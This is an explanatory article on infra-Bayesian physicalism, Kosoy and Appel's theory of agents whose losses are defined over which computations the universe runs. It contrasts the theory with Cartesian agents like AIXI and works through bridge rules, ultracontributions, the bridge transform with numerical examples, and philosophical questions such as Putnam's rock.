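# Goals defined over computations: loss functions in infra-Bayesian physicalism

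## Agents with sensors and the physicalist alternative

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in November 2021, is a mathematical theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions so as to do well by some standard. In most formal work that standard is reward, a number the agent receives along with its other sensory input. Kosoy and Appel's agents instead care about which computations the universe runs and what those computations output, whether or not any sensor detects them. Kosoy and Appel gave their agents this kind of goal because of faults they found in the older model.

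### The Cartesian model and AIXI

In the older model, the agent produces an action, the environment returns a percept, and they continue alternating until a fixed last step, the time horizon. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the agent's history. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so it specifies what the agent would do after every possible history. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses these definitions and treats an environment as a probability distribution over percepts, given the agent's actions. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, and the best policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

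Kosoy and Appel use loss, which is utility with the sign reversed. A loss function assigns each possible outcome a number that the agent tries to minimize. In the model with sensors, the outcomes are complete histories of actions and observations up to the horizon, which Kosoy and Appel call "destinies". For example, if an agent runs for ten steps and its only sensor is a thermometer, its loss for a destiny could be the number of steps on which the thermometer reads below 18 degrees. This loss depends only on the readings, so it is zero if the thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, even in a freezing room.

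Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because the model separates it from its environment and links the two only by actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

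The standard ideal of a Cartesian agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives the simpler ones more weight. Up to a constant factor, its belief is

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that output those percepts when fed those actions. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. It is a definition and no working system, since no computer can evaluate the sum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, on account of how general its class of environments is. The tradition is still current: Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*,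 place "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

However, Bayesian agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Smaller agents have a similar problem, because an agent that is part of the universe is smaller than the universe and cannot hold a full description of it.

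### Bridge rules

A Cartesian hypothesis must also predict the agent's own observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera. The laws of physics alone do not supply these predictions, because they describe the world in terms of quantum fields or particles. The hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, which locates the agent in the universe, translates physical quantities into its observations, and translates its actions back into physical events. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 podcast interview, Kosoy calls this translation "something monstrous" compared with the short equations of the theory itself. The bridge rule makes the true hypothesis complex, even though the agent favors simple ones.

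Kosoy and Appel thought the bridge rule could be a problem for agents that act, even if its length is fixed at perhaps a few thousand bits. A predictor of AIXI's type makes only a limited number of mistakes before it learns those bits. But an agent that must guess a password, and learns from a wrong guess only that it was wrong, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length. The fixed length of the bridge rule also doesn't answer a second complaint, which is more about the odd hypotheses that become simple to describe when observations are the basic vocabulary.

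Suppose that someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. No physicist would take this seriously. But for a Cartesian agent, it is only slightly longer than the ordinary hypothesis, because "all pixels black" is very short to describe in terms of camera readings. If the exception adds ten bits, the agent gives it about a thousandth of the weight of normal physics. Ordinary footage doesn't lower that figure, because the two hypotheses agree about every frame that is not black. Describing the same exception in terms of physics would take far more bits, because the description would have to pick out this camera from all the matter in the universe. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*,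 a follow-up post from 2025, calls this the problem of privilege and reports that solving it was the main motivation for the theory.

A single dark frame would refute the hypothesis in the towel example, but an agent can avoid dark frames. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an extreme case in which AIXI starts with a strong belief that any departure from a particular policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy does tolerably well in the real environment, AIXI always follows it, even where a better one exists, and so never makes the test that would correct its belief. A hypothesis that links a black camera image to a catastrophe could have a similar effect if it is simple enough.

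The other example is about the agent's own existence. The theory of evolution explains why there are people, and people count this in its favour. They then use the theory to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent cannot count its own existence as evidence for a theory, because its hypotheses are about what it will observe given what it does, and so they all presuppose that the agent exists. Suppose an agent like this almost certainly arises in one cosmology and hardly ever in another. Once each cosmology has a bridge rule attached, both start from the agent's first observation, and this difference is lost. In the physicalist theory, a hypothesis can describe a universe with no copy of the agent in it. The agent's choice of policy changes nothing in such a universe, so hypotheses in which it probably exists dominate its decisions.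 This is a little different from ordinary updating on evidence, but it has much the same effect.

Kosoy also worries that intelligent beings in a simpler universe might simulate the agent and write its observations into quantities that are easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. The bridge rule for that simulation could be shorter than the true one. If it were a hundred bits shorter, the agent would favour the simulation by a factor of 2^100, and the simulators could then feed it false predictions whenever they chose. This argument needs more assumptions than the towel example, and the case against bridge rules does not depend on it.

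Wyeth and Hutter study a less drastic alternative to physicalism, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its percepts with a single distribution. They prove that it can fail to learn an environment in which each percept copies the preceding action, if an adversary picks the actions. They also prove that it does learn deterministic environments after the distribution is rescaled. Whether joint AIXI would ever choose the problematic actions itself is an open question, so the approach has not been ruled out. Wyeth and Hutter class infra-Bayesian physicalism among the "more extreme departures" and leave it aside. Joint AIXI changes little about goals, however, because reward is still part of the percept.

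The hypotheses of Kosoy and Appel's physicalist agent describe the universe from outside, without giving the agent's own inputs and outputs a special place. The agent then looks for places where the universe runs the agent's program, and it should expect to see the inputs on which the program runs there. This search uses an operation called the bridge transform, which requires an unusual kind of belief.

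### Belief as a set of measures

Infra-Bayesianism is the decision theory that supplies them. Kosoy and Appel developed it in a sequence of forum posts before they turned to physicalism, and an earlier interview, AXRP (2021), covers those posts. An infra-Bayesian agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian agent uses. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss over the set, as if an adversary picked the distribution after seeing the policy.

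The physicalist theory uses contributions, which are slightly more general than probability distributions. A contribution on a finite set assigns each element a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to at most 1. An ultracontribution is a non-empty set of contributions that is closed, convex and downward closed. Closed means that the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Convex means that it contains every mixture of two members. Downward closed means that if it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that assigns no element a larger number.

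For example, suppose a bit will come up 0 or 1, and an agent can bet on either value or decline to bet. Its loss is 1 for a wrong bet, 0 for a right bet, and 0.5 for declining. The agent's belief is the smallest ultracontribution that contains two measures. The first gives probability 0.8 to the value 0 and 0.2 to the value 1, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

| Choice | Expected loss, first measure | Expected loss, second measure | Worst case | Expected loss, average of the two |
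|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Bet on 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The infra-Bayesian agent declines the bet, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.5. A Bayesian who averaged the two measures would bet on 0 and expect to lose 0.45. Checking the two original measures is enough to find the worst case, because the expected loss under a mixture lies between the values for its parts. The smaller contributions from downward closure cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is never negative.

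Averaging looks better in the table, and it is better if the average is right. Kosoy argues for the set because it guarantees that, if the truth lies anywhere inside it, the agent does no worse than the worst case it computed. She illustrates the danger of averaging with a stream of bits in which only the even-numbered bits follow a pattern. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If they are 1 only a third of the time, none of its hypotheses is true, and it may fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits. The guarantee weakens as the set gets wider, and it makes the agent cautious. In the table, the agent turns down a bet that many people would take.

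### Why one distribution will not do

A Cartesian agent can use either a single distribution or a set of them, depending on how much protection one wants. The physicalist theory needs the set because of what it means for the universe to run a program. Kosoy described an informal test for this on AXRP, which compares how the physical world would look if the program produced one output or another. If the physical world would look different, the universe is running the program.

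A program that outputs 0 or 1, and on which nothing physical depends, should count as idle. Suppose the agent's belief is a single distribution with 50 per cent on each output. Changing every 0 to a 1 while leaving the physical world as it is gives a distribution with 100 per cent on 1, which contradicts the belief. Formally, this looks just like a case in which physics determines the output, so the program counts as running. The same happens for any other program, so under a single distribution roughly all programs count as always running, though the argument can fail for measures with a total below 1. Kosoy's example is the sum 2 + 2. An agent that is certain of the answer has no other answer to compare it with, so for that agent the universe is always running the sum. If the belief is instead the set of all distributions over 0 and 1, the change only turns one member of the set into another.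 This doesn't contradict the belief, so the program can count as idle. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about the output, meaning uncertainty to which it attaches no single probability.

The agent's own choices raise the same difficulty. To evaluate what would follow if its program output "right", an infra-Bayesian agent keeps only the contributions that give zero weight to every other output. Suppose its belief consists of a single distribution, with 0.9 on "left" and 0.1 on "right", together with every contribution below it, and the loss is 1 in either case. When the agent supposes "right", only contributions with a total of 0.1 or less remain, so the expected loss is 0.1. For "left" it is 0.9. The agent would therefore choose "right" merely because it had thought this unlikely. If the belief instead includes every way of splitting the probability between "left" and "right",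 a contribution with a total of 1 remains under each supposition, and both options correctly have a loss of 1.

### The state of the theory

The theory appeared in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. "Naturalized induction" is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. The proofs are in two companion posts. The mathematics covers finite sets and a finite time horizon, and Kosoy told AXRP that the article proves no bounds on a learning agent's loss. A later application, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, still describes the framework as "somewhat tentative". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* expresses more confidence. It lists several old puzzles about agents that the theory resolves besides the problem of privilege, and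 takes the breadth of the list as evidence of some deeper truth. That is a fair reason to study the theory, but a theorem about learning would be a stronger one.

A Cartesian agent's loss is a function of its own actions and observations, so two agents with different sensors have losses over different domains, and it is hard even to state that they want the same thing. It is also awkward for such an agent to care about anything it does not see, as people often do. Kosoy's example is concern for a person who is suffering out of sight. A physicalist hypothesis gives actions and observations no special place, so the destiny can no longer serve as the basic outcome. The physical state of the universe is not a straightforward replacement, because each hypothesis may use its own set of physical states, and a goal stated in the terms of one may have no meaning in another. The loss therefore needs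 a different domain.

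## What the loss function takes as input

Kosoy and Appel define the loss function on pairs. The first member of each pair specifies what every program outputs, and the second specifies how much of this information the physical world reveals. Neither refers to sensors or particles, so two agents with different sensors and different theories of physics can have the same loss function.

### Computational universes and manifest facts

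A computational universe, written y, assigns one output from a finite set to each program on a finite list. Γ is the set of all such assignments. The programs might include one that multiplies two numbers, one that simulates the weather, or the agent's own program running on some history. If there are n programs and each outputs a single bit, Γ has 2^n members.

Most members of Γ are mathematically wrong. If one of the programs multiplies 7 by 9, only members that assign it the output 63 can be correct. The agent needs the wrong ones too, because it can't carry out every computation and so doesn't know which member is correct. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in number theory, up to some enormous limit. It finds one in some members of Γ but not in others.

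Some programs never halt and so have no output, but a computational universe can assign them one anyway. Kosoy told AXRP that she and Appel worried about this at first and then decided it was harmless. Nothing the agent sees will confirm or contradict the assigned output, so the agent stays uncertain about it. Some assignments are also inconsistent. If one program checks whether a certain digit is 3 and another checks whether the same digit is 7, then Γ contains assignments in which both output yes. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests keeping only a subset of Γ that is consistent enough for the purpose at hand.

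The second member of the pair, α, is the subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. The set of all subsets of Γ is written 2^Γ. If a calculator has computed 7 × 9 and displays the answer, the display rules out every universe with a different answer, so the product is 63 in every member of α and the multiplication counts as realized. If nothing anywhere depends on the product, α also contains universes in which it is 16 or 42. A smaller α means that more facts about computations are manifest in the physical world.

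The physical world cannot rule out the correct universe, so y has to be a member of α. The allowed pairs form the set

elΓ = {(y, α) : α ⊆ Γ and y ∈ α},

and a loss function is a function L: elΓ → ℝ, which assigns a real number to each pair.

### All the pairs for two programs

Suppose programs P and Q each output one bit, and let 01 denote the universe in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. Then Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}. This set has 16 subsets, and each universe belongs to 8 of them, so elΓ has 4 × 8 = 32 pairs. Each α in the table gives one pair for every universe it contains.

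| α | What is manifest | Realized programs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | Both outputs | P and Q | 4 |
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | The output of P | P | 4 |
| {00, 10}, {01, 11} | The output of Q | Q | 4 |
| {00, 11} | The outputs match | Neither | 2 |
| {01, 10} | The outputs differ | Neither | 2 |
| {01, 10, 11}, {00, 10, 11}, {00, 01, 11}, {00, 01, 10} | One combination is excluded | Neither | 12 |
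| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing | Neither | 4 |

If α is {10, 11}, P is realized with output 1, and Q is not realized, because its output could be either bit. If α is {00, 11}, the two programs are entangled. This could happen if the only trace of P and Q is a lamp that lights only when their outputs match, and the lamp is on. Neither program is realized, since each could have output 0 or 1, but anyone who learned one output could infer the other. If the list also had a third program that compares the outputs of P and Q, that program would be realized.

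The sets with three members contain even less information. {01, 10, 11} excludes only the case where both outputs are 0. A single program can also be partly realized if it has more than two possible outputs. For instance, the physical world might determine whether a digit is even but not which digit it is. A list of the running programs would miss all of these cases, so the loss takes α as its input instead.

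The two members of a pair affect the loss differently. Suppose an agent wants P to run and output 1, and has a loss of 0 if this happens and 1 otherwise. The loss is 0 only if every member of α assigns 1 to P, which is true of 4 of the 32 pairs. Another agent might want P's output to be 1 whether or not P ever runs, much as a mathematician can hope that a conjecture is true even if nobody ever checks it. This agent's loss depends only on y and is 0 for 16 pairs. The two losses differ on the 12 pairs in which P's output is 1 but is not manifest.

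### From a hypothesis to manifest facts

The bridge transform turns an agent's hypotheses, which are about physics, into beliefs about pairs. Its input is a hypothesis Θ, an ultracontribution on Γ × Φ, where Φ is the set of physical states that the hypothesis uses. Θ has to cover computations and physics jointly, because the connection between them shows which programs are running. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, someone runs a program on a computer without knowing what the result will be. They are uncertain about the output and about the number that will appear on the screen, but they know that the two will be equal.

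The transform's output is an ultracontribution on triples (y, α, x), where x is a physical state and y is always in α. To decide whether it includes a given contribution, apply the following test:

1. Choose any function s from Γ to Γ, and replace every y with s(y), leaving α and x as they were.
2. Delete the weight on any triple in which the new universe is not in α.
3. Forget α, and check whether what remains is one of the contributions in Θ.

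The transform includes the contribution if it passes for every choice of s. If α leaves an output open, changing that output while keeping the physical state fixed should give a result the hypothesis still allows. If the hypothesis doesn't allow the result, the physical state depends on the output, and α is too large.

In the example of the lamp that is on when P and Q match, suppose a contribution puts some weight on the lamp being on with α equal to all of Γ. Changing every y to 01 then gives weight to a world in which the outputs differ and the lamp is on. The hypothesis gives no weight to such a world, so the contribution fails. When the lamp is on, α can therefore only be {00, 11} or a smaller subset of it.

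The transform also limits what an agent can expect about outputs that are not manifest. A lemma in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i*, the first of the two companion posts, shows that if the transformed belief includes a contribution with all its weight on the universe 00 and α = {00, 11}, it also includes one with all its weight on 11 and the same α. The agent judges by the worst case, so when nothing physical settles an output, it has to take into account the alternative to the one it hopes for.

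It is debatable whether the test should allow every function s. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that this does not feel fully principled, since a computational universe assigns outputs to separate programs and an arbitrary function can mix those outputs together. The paper's results mainly need functions that can map any universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

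### A program that may or may not be running

Physical evidence about a program is often noisy, in which case the transform bounds a probability. For example, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the world has two physical states, lamp on and lamp off. According to the hypothesis, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if the output is 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

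| Output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which here is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. The highest probability that the program is unrealized is 1 minus this distance, or 0.3 (Kosoy and Appel, Proposition 2.6). This equals the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the bottom row.

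One half of the proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* shows that the probability that the program is unrealized, meaning α = {0, 1}, is at most 0.3. If we change every output to 0 in any contribution that passes the test, all the weight with α = {0, 1} survives the deletion step, since 0 belongs to that set. The hypothesis must allow what remains, and it gives "output 0, lamp on" at most 0.9 and "output 0, lamp off" at most 0.1. Changing every output to 1 instead gives limits of 0.2 and 0.8. Both sets of limits apply, so the unrealized weight is at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with the lamp off, or 0.3 in total.

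The other half gives a contribution that reaches this limit:

| Output | α | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0}, realized | On | 0.7 |
| 0 | {0, 1}, unrealized | On | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0, 1}, unrealized | Off | 0.1 |

If s leaves 0 alone, the weights add up to 0.9 for lamp on and 0.1 for lamp off, the same as the hypothesis gives for output 0. If s changes 0 to 1, the first row disappears because 1 is not in {0}, leaving 0.2 for lamp on and 0.1 for lamp off. These are no larger than the 0.2 and 0.8 that the hypothesis gives for output 1, and an ultracontribution contains everything below its members, so the contribution passes. The calculation does not depend much on the disputed choice of functions, because the upper limit uses only the two constant functions.

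Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if the program is realized and 1 if it is not. Its worst expected loss is then 0.3. It would be 1 if the lamp behaved identically for both outputs, because the overlap would be complete, and 0 if there were no overlap. This calculation makes precise the informal test Kosoy gave on AXRP, in which the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program.

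The number also has a more physical interpretation. The same two distributions would arise if the world ran the program with probability 0.7 and set the lamp by its output, on for 0 and off for 1, and otherwise ignored the program and turned the lamp on two times in three. The lamp would then be on with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 if the output is 0, and 0.2 if it is 1. By Proposition 2.5, no mixture of this kind can account for the distributions while running the program with a probability below 0.7. This is only a lower bound, because the transformed belief always includes the possibility that the program certainly runs. That possibility is the source of the monotonicity principle, which requires that loss never rise when more facts become manifest.

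The 0.3 also depends on what the hypothesis includes in Φ. Suppose a chip computes the output, stores it, and then drives a faulty lamp. If the hypothesis describes only the lamp, it leaves the program unrealized with probability up to 0.3. If it also describes the chip's memory, there is no overlap, and this probability falls to 0.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has a less contrived case. Its agent measures a qubit, a quantum system with two possible measurement results, and then takes one of two actions. Γ is the set of the agent's policies. There are four, because each result can lead to either action. On the textbook account, the agent fails to see a given result with probability 1/2. The physicalist figure would also be 1/2 if Φ recorded only the agent's memory, but Φ covers the outcomes of all possible measurements on the agent and the qubit together.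 One of these measurements has an outcome with probability 2/3 under one policy and probability 0 under both of the policies that would respond differently to the given result. Whenever that outcome occurs, it rules those two policies out, so the agent's response to the result is manifest. By the same reasoning as for the lamp, the response is unrealized with probability at most 1/3. The two accounts therefore disagree, though the paper proves that they nearly agree for results that are very likely or very unlikely.

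### The loss of a policy

The agent has many hypotheses and a prior, which gives hypothesis Θᵢ the weight ζ(i). The weights add up to 1. To evaluate a policy π, assuming that losses are never negative, the theory proceeds as follows:

1. Apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, which gives a belief about triples (y, α, x).
2. Drop the physical state x, since each hypothesis may have its own Φ and the loss does not use it. This leaves a belief about pairs in elΓ.
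3. Mix these beliefs by the prior: take one contribution from each, multiply it by ζ(i), and add them up. The mixed belief, B, contains every contribution obtainable in this way.
4. Keep only the contributions in B that give zero weight to any pair that does not fit π, which means roughly that the agent's program outputs what π prescribes.
5. Take the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain.

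As a formula, with Fit(π) for the set of pairs that fit the policy,

Lpol(π, ζ) = max Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α),

where the sum runs over all pairs in elΓ, and the maximum is over the contributions θ in B that have all their weight on Fit(π). The best policy is the one with the smallest Lpol.

The agent has to transform each hypothesis before mixing them. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when a program outputs 1 under one hypothesis, and off exactly when it outputs 1 under another. The program is realized under both. But if the agent first mixed the hypotheses half and half over the same two lamp states, the lamp would be on with probability 1/2 whatever the output, and the program could count as unrealized. *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* shows that transforming first never gives a less informative belief than mixing first. The order makes no difference if the hypotheses share no physical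 states.

A complete example uses the earlier programs P and Q and their 32 pairs, with P as the agent's own program, which makes a single decision. The agent wants Q to run, so its loss is 1 if Q is unrealized and 0 otherwise. Under the first hypothesis, which has weight 0.6, an output of 1 from the agent starts a machine that runs Q and displays the result on the unreliable lamp from the last example. An output of 0 leaves the machine off. Under the second hypothesis, which has weight 0.4 and describes the machine in terms of voltages, an output of 0 starts the machine, which records Q's output perfectly, and an output of 1 leaves it off. Both hypotheses have complete Knightian uncertainty about what P and Q output.

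| Policy | Worst loss, first hypothesis | Worst loss, second hypothesis | Lpol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58 |
| Output 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |

The agent outputs 1 by a narrow margin, and would switch if the weight of the first hypothesis fell below about 0.59. Weights are never negative, so a mixture gives no weight to the pairs that do not fit π only if each of its parts does the same. One can therefore find the worst case for each hypothesis separately. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses by weight, as an ordinary Bayesian would. It can combine a hypothesis about lamps with one about voltages because after the second step both are beliefs about the same 32 pairs.

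Lpol contains no observations. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the formalism is "updateless", meaning the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and does not revise its beliefs as it goes along. Evidence still affects what the agent does because, for example, its planned response to seeing a red room matters mainly under hypotheses in which the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input.

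Lpol is a definition, and computing it by listing the pairs is infeasible. Three one-bit programs give 1,024 pairs, and ten give 2^1033. Kosoy expects how hard it is to find a good policy to depend on the prior, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a prior over all programs leads to the uncomputable AIXI and a prior over small, simple environments leads to a tractable problem. She had some very preliminary tractability results for infra-Bayesian agents with sensors, but the general question was still open in 2022.

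## The theory that value belongs to computations

The agent discards the physical state before it calculates any loss, so physics can matter to it only through computations. Kosoy and Appel defend this as a position about value, which they call the computationalist stance. It holds that value belongs to the computations that physical processes realize, and never to the physical states or processes themselves. If a friend's happiness is valuable, the value lies in the computation that the friend's brain carries out, and the neurons matter only because they carry it out. Their immediate reason for the stance is technical, because a loss defined on physical states would need a translation from each hypothesis into some fixed vocabulary, which would be another bridge rule. The stance is also a philosophical claim, and a partly controversial one.

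### Minds, value and representation

The stance is that only computations matter. Two different claims are easily confused with it. One is that minds are computations, so anything running the right program has a mind. The other is that a loss function on pairs (y, α) can represent anyone's values, whatever those values are about.

It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another. A person who thinks that minds are computations may also think that an uninhabited canyon has value that doesn't depend on anything it computes. A diamond has no mind, but Kosoy and Appel sketch a loss function for an agent that wants diamonds. The designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and the agent wants the universe to realize computations that simulate this physics with a lot of diamond in it. The designer need not believe that diamonds are computations, though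 the agent might be satisfied with simulated ones.

The mathematics requires only a loss function L. Lpol has a value for any L, whatever the reasons for choosing it. The claim that minds are computations becomes important when the goal is about people, and Kosoy and Appel think most human values are about people. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in an AXRP interview that one can treat a whole society as a computation made up of people and their interactions.

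### Functionalism and updateless decision theory

The claim about minds comes from functionalism, which holds that a state is pain because of its role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, regardless of the material. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) describes the version that the ambitions of artificial intelligence depend on, in which anything that implements an automaton from a certain class has a mind. Functionalism leaves open what an agent should want.

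Goals over computations descend more directly from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai's agent is a program S that takes an input X and returns an output. If it returns Y, every program that calls S on X receives Y, and the agent can trace how those programs run afterwards. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that calls S. The agent's utility is a function of a list ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where each Ei is the execution history of program Pi.

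In one of Dai's examples, a program starts the agent with a balance of $100 and takes a coin toss as input. On heads, the agent chooses whether to pay $100. On tails, the program adds $10,000 if a predictor expects that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent wants the highest average final balance over the two runs. If the predictor is always right, paying gives an average of (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050 and refusing gives (100 + 100)/2 = $100, so the agent pays. The agent's utility depends on the final value of a variable in the program, not on a reward received through a sensor.

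In Kosoy and Appel's notation, Dai's utility is a function of y alone, so it does not matter whether anything physical runs P1. Kosoy and Appel's agent can also care whether a calculation takes place. Dai suggests as a default that all mathematical structures might exist physically, but adds that an agent with preferences about the structures themselves doesn't need them to exist physically. McAllister's formal restatement, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), gives each program a set of execution histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. The mathematically wrong members of Γ have a similar function.

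Dai left open how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs. Kosoy and Appel address the first problem with Knightian uncertainty over Γ. The translation problem remains, since someone still has to choose the loss function L.

### Putnam's rock

The theory that value belongs to computations works only if there is a fact about which computations a physical object performs. Hilary Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. Such an automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that determines which state comes next, and the simplest kind takes no input.

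Chalmers sets out the argument with an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so its states in successive minutes can be labelled s1 to s7. Suppose A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6". The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. Similar labels exist for any other automaton. Oron Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, recalls John Searle's related claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If this were right, a rock could satisfy an agent that wanted the universe to run a happy person's program.

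Chalmers replies that an object must do more than match the automaton on one run. Its transitions must be reliable, so that it would still go from A to B if conditions around it were slightly different. Labeling a rock's states does not ensure this. If the automaton has further states C and D that did not occur in the run, the object must also have physical states corresponding to them, and must make the correct transitions if it is ever in one.

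However, Chalmers goes on to show that these requirements are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For an automaton that alternates between A and B, or between C and D if it starts there, the following labels work:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
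| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The clock's next step leads from any labelled state to the right successor. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and radioactive decay might provide a clock, so a great many objects meet even the stronger conditions. Chalmers therefore turns to a different class of automata and argues that implementing one of these puts a very strong constraint on an object.

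The bridge transform handles these cases differently. Suppose an automaton is complicated enough that the agent doesn't know its state after a million steps, and a program that outputs this state is on the list. Under any sensible hypothesis, the rock behaves the same way whatever the output is. The distributions therefore overlap completely, and the program can be unrealized with probability 1. The same is true of the clock and dial. The labels would have to change if the output changed, but the philosopher supplies them and they aren't part of the rock. If the philosopher wrote them down, the writing would depend on the output, and the universe would have run the program. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related point that the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on could "implement" any Turing machine in Putnam's sense, because the mapping only lists the steps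 of the computation.

Chalmers's test and the transform both rule out Putnam's rock, but they use different counterfactuals. Chalmers keeps the automaton fixed and considers what the object would do from another physical state. Under the transform, what matters is whether the physical world would differ if the program's output were different. This is stricter than Chalmers's test about the clock and dial, but more lenient about records. A sheet of paper printed with the automaton's final state makes that output manifest, even though the paper does not go through the automaton's steps. If the steps matter, L has to refer to programs that output them.

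The transform's answer also depends on the hypothesis, because only the hypothesis specifies how a rock would look if a program had an output that it mathematically cannot have. A contrived hypothesis could link the rock's atoms to the program's output, and the transform would then count the program as running in the rock. Describing such a link takes many bits, so an agent that favors simple hypotheses should give this one very little weight. The reply to Putnam is therefore incomplete without a simplicity prior. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should favor simplicity, but that the article does not define such a prior for this setting.

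Shagrir also worries that an object implementing several suitable automata might have several minds at once. This is less of a problem for a loss function, because α can make any number of programs manifest together. For example, a calculator that shows 63 has also settled whether the product is odd. But whoever writes L must decide whether to count a person's program separately from a coarser version of it that the same brain implements.

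### Are manifest facts objective?

Since a hypothesis belongs to an agent, Kosoy and Appel consider whether it is merely a matter of opinion which facts are manifest. At first it seems to be, because an agent that starts with more mathematical knowledge would find more computations realized. An agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals counts the sum as always running. Likewise, an agent whose hypothesis allows only the value 3 for a certain digit counts that digit as manifest, whatever the physical world contains.

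Kosoy and Appel then point out that an agent's knowledge is itself physical. When an agent learns the digit, its memory, which is part of the universe, comes to depend on the digit. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist who will learn the digit must agree that the digit is manifest, even without knowing the digit itself. They cautiously conclude that manifest facts may be objective in some sense after all.

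Suppose Ana has worked out the digit and Ben has not. Ben knows that Ana's memory depends on the digit, so they agree that the universe has computed it. In a universe that contains only a rock, the digit is still manifest under Ana's hypothesis, which excludes every other value, but it need not be under Ben's. Ben can't appeal to Ana's memory there, because that universe doesn't contain Ana. The disagreement doesn't affect Ana's decisions, since her policy changes nothing in a universe without her.

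Disagreements in universes the agents can affect would be more serious, especially if Ana were an AI meant to pursue Ben's goals. They could have the same loss function and still disagree about how well things were going. Kosoy and Appel therefore think agreement between an AI and its user about manifest facts is probably important, but they have no theorem about when physicalist agents must agree.

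### Exact copies count once

The pair (y, α) does not include the number of copies of a program. If one computer has made a program's output manifest, a second computer that runs the same program on the same input excludes nothing more from α. The loss stays the same, so exact copies count only once.

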